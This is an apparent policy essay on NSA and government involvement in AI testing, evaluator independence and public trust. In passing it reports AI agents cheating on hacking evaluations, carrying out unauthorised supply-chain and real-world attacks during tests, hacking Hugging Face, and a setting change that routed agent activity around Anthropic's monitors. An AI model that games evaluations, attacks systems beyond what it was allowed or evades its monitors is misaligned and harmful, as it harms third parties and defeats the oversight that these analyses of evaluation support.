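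Cryptographers could avoid the generator once they had heard the warning, but most people didn't choose which generator their software used. RSA Security had made it the default in a toolkit it sold to other software makers. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a secret contract. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

That September, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme costing about $250 million a year that tried, among other things, to influence encryption standards. The New York Times reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness the Microsoft researchers had found. NIST advised people to stop using the generator within days and dropped it from its draft standard in April 2014.

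A backdoor built by a government agency may also help other attackers. In 2012, someone broke into the code of the network equipment maker Juniper Networks and replaced Q, a constant its firewalls used to generate random numbers for encryption. Anyone who knew the secret number behind the new Q could decrypt customers' private traffic. Juniper found the change in 2015.

NIST asked its outside advisory board to investigate NIST's conduct, and the board recruited seven experts, including Ronald Rivest, whose NSF grant the NSA had once opposed. They reported in July 2014 that NIST had deferred too much to the NSA. They advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. They did not recommend that NIST stop consulting the NSA, since federal law required the consultation.

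Because the standards were published, the NSA's critics could eventually examine them. Academics could attack DES for decades, and Shumow and Ferguson found the trapdoor using only the text of the standard. The United States now has an official test of AI models that outsiders can't read.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns the defence of computer networks, but its third section gave officials 60 days to set up the arrangements for testing AI models.

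Clause 3(a) requires the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop "a classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and this one measures only advanced hacking ability. A model could score below the threshold and still be very good at deceiving its users or designing pathogens, and the order provides no similar test for those abilities. The agencies in charge must consult NIST, the parent of the Commerce Department's testing centre, but NIST is not one of them.

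Under the same clause, the NSA's director makes the final decision on the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. Companies and researchers have no say in the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a "covered frontier model", so readers cannot tell which existing models would qualify.

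Officials may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, took this to mean that the NSA's director would decide (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A safety researcher can therefore ask for the assessments but has no right to them. If officials share one with her, she has a reason to stay on good terms with the NSA so that they will share others.

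Under clause 3(b), companies can voluntarily ask whether a model under development is a covered frontier model and, if so, give the government up to 30 days of early access. The access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, which protect the company's secrets but could stop a government tester from warning outsiders about a flaw. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the cut because 90 days was longer than a product cycle. The Congressional Research Service warned that a short review might miss some risks.

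The company and the government also choose the trusted partners together, so either side could keep out a safety group it found too critical.

Clause 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. But the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model, or a researcher whom officials have refused as a trusted partner, would have to sue under some other law.

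### The Commerce Department's testing centre

Commerce Department staff were already doing some of this work. The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let it test major models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI published some of its findings, including security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

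A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work that CAISI already did.

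Members of both parties objected. Budd wrote to the White House on 30 June to ask that CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the agency to work with CAISI. In August Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained in a letter that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Under Trump's AI plan, CAISI was supposed to publish such findings as appropriate. Khanna also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its agreements with technology companies.

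The halt was partial. In July CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading American models and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. American officials had little reason to keep those findings quiet. If CAISI published only its results on foreign models, readers could not use them to judge whether American models were any safer.

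CAISI's leadership was also unstable. In April 2026 the administration removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, and Khanna wrote that many people blamed his removal on the administration's hostility to the company. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since served as acting director of CAISI as well. As an acting director with another agency to run, he is poorly placed to argue with the White House about what the centre may publish.

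By October the centre had its current name, CAISSI. That month the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

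By November, the centre's staff had reportedly been asked to answer informally to a White House office, and some people thought this might bring the centre more attention and money, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). They may be right, since the centre has had very little of either. But staff who depend on the White House for both will find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses the president.

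### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the end of July and explained it to invited companies on 4 August. They told the companies that the government would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Some people in the industry worried that companies left out of the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

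Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of the framework, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers only closed models, those whose weights the developer keeps private, and only if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, though it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and record who used it. Several offices would take part in the review.

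Independent researchers can at least study open models without official approval, since the framework states that it doesn't restrict models already released openly. But if the best closed models are months ahead, researchers limited to open ones will often learn about a danger after it has appeared in closed models.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of presidential power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know who the trusted partners were and what legal authority the government was using. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argued on the group's behalf that officials were choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, with no outside oversight.

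In September the two sides agreed on a narrower list of documents. The government then declined to produce them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Its letter of 30 October covered 30 records totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026):

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
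|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is more plausible for the hacking tasks in the benchmark than for a seven-page framework that officials had already explained to several companies. But outsiders cannot tell how much the framework reveals about the tests. No court had ruled on the government's grounds by early November.

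The list of withheld records shows that officials sent the first message approving trusted partners on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so they were already deciding who got early access while they were still writing the rules. They also explained that they had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists. An independent evaluator such as METR, which uses models free of charge and doesn't operate critical infrastructure, might not appear on such a list.

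### Models held back

Officials began restricting models before they had finished the framework. In June the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic". Later that month two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), but OpenAI planned a limited release.

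In December VandeHei reported that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed their release, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but approved of it as "smart, proactive thinking". He did not identify the models or his sources.

A government that cannot require a licence has no formal way to reject a model, but a company might still comply to protect its contracts, especially after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called the framework voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than Biden's policies.

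The models that officials held back are probably the ones that safety researchers most need to study. If the NSA stopped a model because it could break into power grids, researchers would want to know how the ability arose and whether ordinary safety training had failed to control it. If the NSA was wrong, they would want to know which test had misled it. While the models stay secret, the same few officials and companies have to find these answers themselves.

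### Arguments for and against a secret test

The NSA's supporters can make a strong argument from its expertise. VandeHei wrote that the NSA was the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack top models thoroughly and handle an encryption crisis. The UK AI Security Institute has made a similar argument for government testing in general, saying that state evaluators have unique expertise in using information relevant to national security.

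Secrecy also makes some tests more useful. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but grants that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A developer that knew the tasks could also train a model to do well or badly on them.

Hickok objects that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO, the congressional audit office, no role. Small companies, academics and journalists cannot find out how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. The NSA could hold back one company's model after it solves 62 of 100 tasks, and a month later clear a rival's that solved 64. The second decision might reflect better safeguards, a revised threshold or favouritism, but outsiders wouldn't know about the discrepancy.

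Outsiders also can't tell whether the test is reliable. Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks, the threshold is 24, and a model has an even chance of solving each one. It will usually solve about 20, but it will reach the threshold about 13% of the time by luck. Officials could reduce the error by using more tasks or repeating the test, but outsiders don't know whether they do.

Published research shows that such details matter. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. It also found that raising an AI agent's computing limit changes how capable the agent appears. The NSA's specialists have probably read this work and may have allowed for both problems. But if they made a mistake, the independent researchers best able to notice it have no access to the test.

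Much of the disagreement is about how much has to be secret. There is a good case for hiding the test tasks. It is harder to see how an adversary would benefit from knowing how many models the NSA had tested and how many it had asked companies to delay. Critics would learn a lot from those numbers, because they could compare them with the administration's description of the scheme as voluntary.

A completely public process has also failed. NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, received a public warning about it, and kept it for six more years. Outsiders can find a problem, but someone with authority has to act on it, which is one reason for proposals to put an evaluator outside the executive branch.

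### Testing in Britain

British officials also changed the name and remit of their institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* put "both AI safety and security" within the institute's scope when it was founded in 2023. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Researchers who study discrimination by AI lost a possible government partner, but the institute has kept working on preventing models from escaping human control.

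The institute has also kept publishing after CAISI largely stopped. In spring 2026 it released results on the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These findings named products from companies whose cooperation the institute needs.

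In August the AI Security Institute published its *Incident Report* on a failure in its own testing. Staff had given AI agents a hacking challenge with internet access and run it 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations online. The institute contained the problem within about an hour of finding it and paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most testing around the end of September and explained the changes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

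The institute might have struggled to keep the incident quiet, since it affected people outside the institute, but it published technical details as well. In October it followed up with an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Independent evaluators who run similar tests can now check their controls against a real failure.

UK AISI also influences standards. Other national institutes and independent evaluators use its free testing software, Inspect, which could become the industry standard, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). If it did, decisions by a few British officials would affect how everyone measures AI models. But Inspect's code is public, so a researcher who thinks it measures something badly can show why and change her own copy. UK AISI also wants to help develop good practice that could later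 inform formal standards, but it says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements on companies.

Outsiders cannot count the results that UK AISI has decided not to publish. The institute also relies on companies to give it models voluntarily, and that access could easily disappear. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until American officials had tested them. Anthropic appears to have complied by withholding Mythos 5.1 (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

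An American official said that the developers were American companies and that the government wanted to secure its own systems first. That aim is sensible if a model can find weaknesses in American networks, but it doesn't explain why a close ally with experienced testers couldn't help look for them. UK AISI got its access back after 17 days. If the White House kept a similar request in place for months, the institute could still publish whatever it liked, but it would be reporting on models the public was already using.

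## Effects on public trust

Trust is an audience's belief that an expert will tell the truth, and trustworthiness is whether the expert would. An evaluator is trustworthy if it is good at finding dangers and would report one that its funders wanted to hide. Audiences can distrust work that deserves trust or trust work that doesn't. For example, critics wrongly suspected the S-boxes of the Data Encryption Standard, and many companies wrongly relied on Dual_EC_DRBG.

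Suppose half of all new models are dangerous. An honest evaluator clears 90% of the safe models and mistakenly clears 10% of the dangerous ones, so a model it clears is 90% likely to be safe. A captured evaluator also clears 90% of the safe models, but it clears 70% of the dangerous ones to please the agency that captured it, so a model it clears is only 56% likely to be safe. A reader who thinks the evaluator is equally likely to be honest or captured should conclude that a cleared model is 69% likely to be safe.

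The honest evaluator has then lost much of its ability to reassure her, even though it did nothing wrong. Its warnings lose less credibility. If it reports that a model is dangerous, she should still be 86% sure that it is, because both evaluators rarely call a safe model dangerous. If she instead suspected the agency of exaggerating threats to win money or powers, the evaluator's warnings would lose more credibility than its reassurances.

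Readers do not have to trust an evaluator as much if they can check its evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that standards for AI safety cannot rest on opaque judgement, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. When the evidence is secret, readers have to rely on their opinion of the agency, as they did when the Atomic Energy Commission denied punishing Gofman and Tamplin.

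### Simon and Speck

The NSA tried for more than three years to make two of its ciphers, Simon and Speck, an international standard. NSA researchers designed them for small, cheap devices, such as light bulbs and door locks, and published them in June 2013, the month newspapers began printing Edward Snowden's documents. In autumn 2014 the American delegation proposed them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The NSA said it wanted to help the Defense Department buy secure equipment from commercial manufacturers.

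Many delegates were wary because ISO had earlier adopted Dual_EC_DRBG and then withdrawn its approval. The project's editors, who handled the objections, were two of the NSA employees who had designed the ciphers. Participants recalled that at a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, an NSA official called Dual_EC_DRBG the "elephant in the room" but said the agency had apologised and it was time to move on. A German delegate then wrote to dozens of cryptographers that all seven German experts were "very concerned", according to Reuters. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told Reuters, "I don't trust the designers." *ISO/IEC SC 27, NSA, Shrimp and Crab* (2016), a report from the next meeting, in Tampa, describes heated debates.

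Designers of a cipher normally explain which attacks they tried and why they expect the cipher to resist them. The NSA gave no such explanation until spring 2017, when it circulated 22 pages that relied mainly on attacks outsiders had published. It also said that every version had a security margin of more than 25%, meaning that more than a quarter of its rounds were beyond the reach of the best attack.

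Critics combined the NSA's own figures and calculated margins of at most 18% for Speck and as little as 12.5% for one version of Simon. The NSA replied that the critics had treated a very cautious estimate about Simon as exact, and it halved that estimate. Its editors would not say whether the agency knew of attacks that academics had not published. The NSA did assure the ISO group in writing that it knew of no technique for exploiting the ciphers, but delegates who distrusted the agency could not check this.

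The proposal needed about two-thirds of the votes cast for or against it. In early 2017 it got 15 out of 23, one too few. The NSA then dropped all but the strongest versions, which passed the next ballot by 15 votes to 7 but fell short in a third, 14 to 8. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. The working group's experts said that the designers had refused requests for more information and that there was not enough confidence in the ciphers. They added that their decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' security.

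Nobody had broken the full version of either NSA cipher, and Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported them for that reason. The security expert Bruce Schneier also doubted that they had backdoors (Schneier, 2018, *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*). The NSA's past conduct therefore probably helped lead the ISO to reject two ciphers that may be sound.

The case does not show how much of the opposition came from distrust. Delegates also had technical objections, including that the dropped versions encrypted data in small blocks, which has a known weakness. Curtis Dukes, a former head of the NSA's defensive division, told Reuters there were legitimate questions about whether anyone needed the new ciphers. A company with a clean record might also have lost if it had refused to answer the same questions. More countries voted for the ciphers than against them in all three ballots, but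 the NSA lost because the rules allowed a determined minority to block a standard.

### Whom the public trusts

The ISO delegates were specialists who had spent years on the question. Most evidence about the wider public comes from opinion polls with questions about broad groups such as "independent experts" or "federal agencies".

Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports the results of 2,036 interviews with Americans between 28 August and 4 September 2025. The pollsters asked how much they trusted various groups "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails". The table shows the share who trusted each group a lot or to some extent.

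| Group | All | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 56% | 56% | 59% | 48% |
| Technology companies developing AI | 50% | 55% | 50% | 41% |
| Federal agencies | 42% | 50% | 40% | 33% |

Fathom has an interest in this result because it campaigns for independent verification organisations, licensed outside bodies that would check AI systems. *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* calls them "a key component" of Fathom's work. Fathom takes no donations from companies. The first option's full wording was flattering because it described experts "including those from groups representing the public interest", but plain "independent organizations" did almost as well, at 54%. Fathom's summary also puts trust in the federal government at 35%, but in the full results that figure refers to elected officials in Washington.

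In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 24% had some or a lot. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Fathom had found much more trust a year earlier, but it asked about the companies themselves rather than their leaders, so the two figures don't measure a trend. Opinion may have worsened after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

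Quinnipiac also found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet "independent safety standards", even if this slowed development. Kalkar and colleagues cite both polls as evidence of growing public demand for independent evaluation. The polls do show support for the idea, but people can want independent tests and still distrust a particular evaluator.

Whether government or companies do better in a survey depends partly on the wording of the question. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, asked Americans who should determine the development of advanced AI. National regulators ranked near the top and technology companies ranked fourth. Fathom's respondents, however, trusted companies more than federal agencies. People may want regulators to be in charge without expecting them to do the job well.

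*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted in March and April 2025, that asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a partnership between countries or one between government and business. Only a moderate number chose the US government alone, even though most respondents thought it important for the United States to lead in AI.

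People seem to distinguish between writing AI rules and running safety tests. In a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to run safety tests, while 54% wanted the government to make rules. *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025) describes a similar preference for independence in Britain, where 89% supported an independent AI regulator in polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body.

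The categories in these polls are too broad to show whether a government tie damages trust. Fathom did not tell respondents who would pay the independent experts. If respondents had known that the experts were under contract to the NSA, some might have trusted them less and others more.

### The dispute over METR

Evaluators can also lose trust over ties unrelated to government. METR gets some money from the British state, but its critics in September 2026 focused on its links with AI companies and effective altruism. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed that AI companies give evaluators such as METR employee-like access. *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026), published in the New York Post, mocked the group as "woke elitists". It linked METR to effective altruism, whose followers had included Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted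 cryptocurrency fraudster and early investor in Anthropic.

Other critics had better arguments than those about a person's politics, which reveal little about whether a test is sound. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quoted METR's admission that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges praised METR's candour but thought the rules for accountants would probably require it to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. He also objected that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could end its access at will.

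In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident was married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR. METR said that it refused company money and that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the field had always been small and that former company employees were well qualified to test the companies' models.

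METR's reply addresses money and the timing of one appointment, but not friendships or the hope of a future job. There is no public evidence that any of these ties changed a finding, but a sceptical reader would still have to trust METR that none did, much as the ISO delegates had to trust the NSA.

Existing rules do not cover some of these ties. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. The AI Evaluator Forum has its own standard for independence, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman doubts that the standard can stop an evaluator from softening a report to keep its access.

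Officials who distrust METR might prefer a contractor such as Booz Allen, which already tests AI systems for clients. That choice might satisfy critics who worry about company influence, but it would give people who worry about the NSA a new reason for doubt, because Booz Allen earns most of its revenue from the US government.

### Would a government seal help?

A government could try to settle such disputes by certifying evaluators or approving their results. Fathom's figures suggest that this would reassure some Americans more than others, since half of Republicans but only a third of independents trusted federal agencies. These figures may depend on who is president.

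Many Americans want the government to oversee AI safety but dislike how the current administration handles AI. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky AI system. In another pollster's October survey, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People who hold both views might support government safety approvals in principle but doubt those issued by this administration.

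A hospital manager choosing software may have no time to read a safety report, so a seal could be useful even if it reveals little. A safety researcher would want to see the evidence. Because officials told CAISI to halt its published reviews, the researcher might reasonably suspect that a seal without a report concealed an unwelcome result.

Foreign governments have a further reason for caution because the NSA breaks into foreign networks. If its testers found that a model could exploit a weakness in another country's power grid, the agency might prefer to keep the weakness secret. Germany, Japan and Israel opposed the NSA's Simon and Speck ciphers despite being close American partners, so friendly relations alone may not persuade a government to accept the agency's judgement of an AI model.

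Joint testing might help public trust, because each government's staff could check the other's work. When CAISI and UK AISI assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together, British readers did not have to rely on the Americans alone. Chinese readers might still have dismissed the result as the work of China's rivals.

### Measuring the effect

None of these polls and disputes measures how a tie to a security agency changes belief in an AI safety finding, but a survey experiment could. Researchers would show everyone the same one-page account of a test, except for the result and who had paid the evaluator. The funder, assigned at random, might be a charity, an AI company, the NSA with no control over publication, or the NSA with a veto over publication. Half of each group would read that the model was safe and half that it was dangerous. All respondents would then estimate how likely the model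 was to help someone break into a computer network.

This design has eight groups. If about half of respondents believed the finding, each group would need roughly 1,600 people, or nearly 13,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two funders. The researchers should also run the study in several countries and recruit some officials and technical experts, because the people who rejected Simon and Speck were not typical of the public. The results might exaggerate the funder's effect, since people reading about a real test often never learn who funded it.

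A second experiment could compare a sound test with one that had an obvious flaw, such as a benchmark of only five tasks. If the NSA's name made respondents more likely to believe both, the agency would lend credibility to bad work as well as good. If respondents rejected both, a careful evaluator would lose credibility by accepting the agency's money, even if its contract left it free to publish.

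## Arrangements that protect independence

An organisation can protect its independence most easily before an agency offers it anything, because afterwards it has something to lose. It can limit the funding it accepts, separate its staff and decide in advance which contract terms it will refuse. Legislators and AI companies will mostly decide who licenses evaluators and who gives them access to models, so the organisation has much less influence over those decisions.

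### Inside the organisation

A cap on any one funder's share of income mainly protects an organization's freedom to leave that funder. A nonprofit might refuse to take more than 20% of its budget from one government, including all its agencies. If it lost that 20%, a reserve of four months' spending could cover the gap for 20 months. The cap slows growth, because a nonprofit that raises $4 million elsewhere could accept only $1 million from the government.

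The ceiling tends to fail when a group is already in trouble. If other donors withdrew $1 million, the government's share would rise to 25% without the government paying any more. The group would then have to hand money back when it could least afford to, and its board would be tempted to waive the rule. A ceiling on money also doesn't limit other kinds of dependence. A group that got only 5% of its income from the NSA could still be captured if it relied on the agency for all of its attack data.

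A public register of funders and conflicts of interest helps protect evaluators' freedom to reach their own findings, because outsiders can see who might have pressed for different ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that American audit firms must describe in writing any relationships that might reasonably bear on their independence, both before taking on a client and every year afterwards. An AI evaluator could do the same for its government ties. Its register would give the size and publication terms of each contract, and list staff who hold security clearances, must submit their writing to an agency for review for the rest of their lives, or have applied for a government job.

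Such a register would intrude on people's privacy and put off some candidates. An agency might also classify the contract itself, so the register would omit the entry readers most need. The organisation could avoid this by refusing any contract it can't list.

Disclosure can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose the conflict, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

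Separating cleared staff from uncleared staff protects the uncleared staff's freedom to publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies could show their most sensitive material to only part of an auditing team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. A nonprofit could treat government secrets the same way. For example, three cleared researchers might work in a separate office on separate computers, while their uncleared colleagues design public tests and write public reports.

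This is expensive for a small group, and the cleared staff may still steer the others' work without explaining why. A rule against cleared staff setting the public team's agenda would help, but American rules generally require the head of an organisation that handles classified information to hold a clearance. The nonprofit could put the secret work in a subsidiary with its own director, if it could afford a second management team.

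METR already separates its staff by project to protect secrets, mostly those of AI companies. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within METR, and marks the level on documents and chat channels. Only the researchers testing an unreleased model can see its output. They refer to the model by a codename, such as "playful-panda", and work on a private copy of METR's code. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

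Most of METR's staff therefore don't know most of its secrets and have less to hide when they speak. METR also shares its methods and test tasks more widely among staff, and eventually publishes much of this work. But colleagues outside a project can't check its results. Staff may comment on AI companies only from public information. Except in official statements, METR also asks them to avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company's model can come close to doing a certain task. A staff member who knew from secret tests that a company's public claim was misleading couldn't say so when speaking for herself. METR can loosen these rules because it wrote them, but it couldn't loosen an agency's secrecy rules.

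### What a contract can promise

Federal policy already discourages security reviews of unclassified fundamental research, so contract terms matter most for research that draws on secrets. The most basic protection is a nonprofit's right to publish if the agency has not objected within a fixed period, such as 30 days. This prevents officials from blocking a paper by failing to respond, but it also gives a busy reviewer a reason to object to everything just before the deadline.

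The contract should therefore limit what the agency can object to. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed similar limits for evaluators who work inside AI companies. According to Charnock and colleagues, a company could remove material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to others, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The term "security-sensitive" would be far too broad for an agency that regards most of its work as sensitive. A better contract would name particular secrets, such as the location of a vulnerable facility, the working steps of an attack, or the identity of an intelligence source. The agency may respond by sharing less, because it cannot predict every secret that a paper might reveal.

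When an agency gives written reasons for each deletion, the researcher can see whether it objects to disclosing a secret or to her conclusion. This helps protect her freedom to reach a finding as well as her freedom to publish. The reasons are less useful if they are classified, since only her cleared colleagues could read them, or if the agency copies the same sentence onto every page.

An outside appeal is harder to arrange. Kalkar and colleagues want a neutral arbitrator to make binding decisions when AI companies refuse to give evaluators information, but a contract cannot give an outsider the power to declassify government secrets. A 2009 executive order lets people with authorised access challenge a classification and appeal to an interagency panel, but its members all work for the executive branch. A panel chosen jointly by the nonprofit and the agency could at least decide whether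 a deletion fell within the agreed categories and publish how often it disagreed with the agency.

The least demanding protection is the right to disclose that something is missing. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should also say whether the missing material affects their conclusions. They note that METR disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report* that some context was missing but did not mark every omission. A spy would probably learn little from a notice such as "four passages removed", though an agency could object that even the number of deletions reveals something. Readers might still imagine something worse than what the agency deleted.

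### Three drafts of one contract

A hypothetical nonprofit spends $6 million a year. A security agency wants it to test whether AI models could help someone disrupt railway signalling, and offers to share secret reports of past attacks. The nonprofit considers three drafts of the contract.

In Draft A, the agency writes the test questions and scores the answers. It can delete anything from the nonprofit's papers at any time, and the nonprofit can't mention the contract. The agency pays $3 million a year, half the budget. If the nonprofit leaves, it can't study attacks on transport for five years.

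Draft B lets the nonprofit choose its own methods and write the questions, as long as they concern railway signalling. The agency has 90 days to delete anything that could "harm national security". It explains its deletions orally and hears any appeal itself. The nonprofit can announce the contract but not the deletions. The agency pays $1.5 million a year and can end the contract with 60 days' notice.

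Under Draft C, the nonprofit can add its own questions, including ones about the agency's earlier tests. The agency has 30 days to remove three named kinds of secret and must give written reasons, and a jointly chosen panel hears appeals. The nonprofit can say how many passages are missing and whether they affect its conclusion. It receives $900,000 a year, or 15% of its budget, plus six months' staff costs if the agency ends the contract early.

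| Freedom | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| To choose the question | Lost | Kept within the topic | Kept |
| To reach the finding | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| To publish | Lost | Depends on the agency | Kept, apart from named secrets |
| To leave | Lost | Weakened | Kept, but staff must keep the secrets |

Suppose the agency has secretly assured ministers that a model can complete none of the 30 test tasks, and the model then completes 9. Under Draft A, the public learns nothing, while under Draft B, the agency could decide that releasing the score would harm national security, and the paper would describe the test without its result.

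Under Draft C, the nonprofit could publish the score unless officials classified the score itself. It probably couldn't reveal the agency's mistake, because the earlier assessment is classified and the contract doesn't override secrecy law. The nonprofit's uncleared staff could reduce this problem by building a second test from public reports of attacks. If the model also did well on it, the nonprofit could publish the result without asking anyone.

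The agency has little reason to offer Draft C if another group will sign Draft A. The standard terms that Brundage and colleagues recommend for AI companies would also work in negotiations with agencies. If all twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum refused terms like Draft A, an agency would have to offer something better, find a contractor outside the forum, or do the work itself.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

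The employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would also make it easier for an evaluator to leave an agency. METR had already tried such access at Anthropic in March, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing one software setting could route an agent's activity around the monitoring. Anthropic fixed another flaw within a day of hearing about it.

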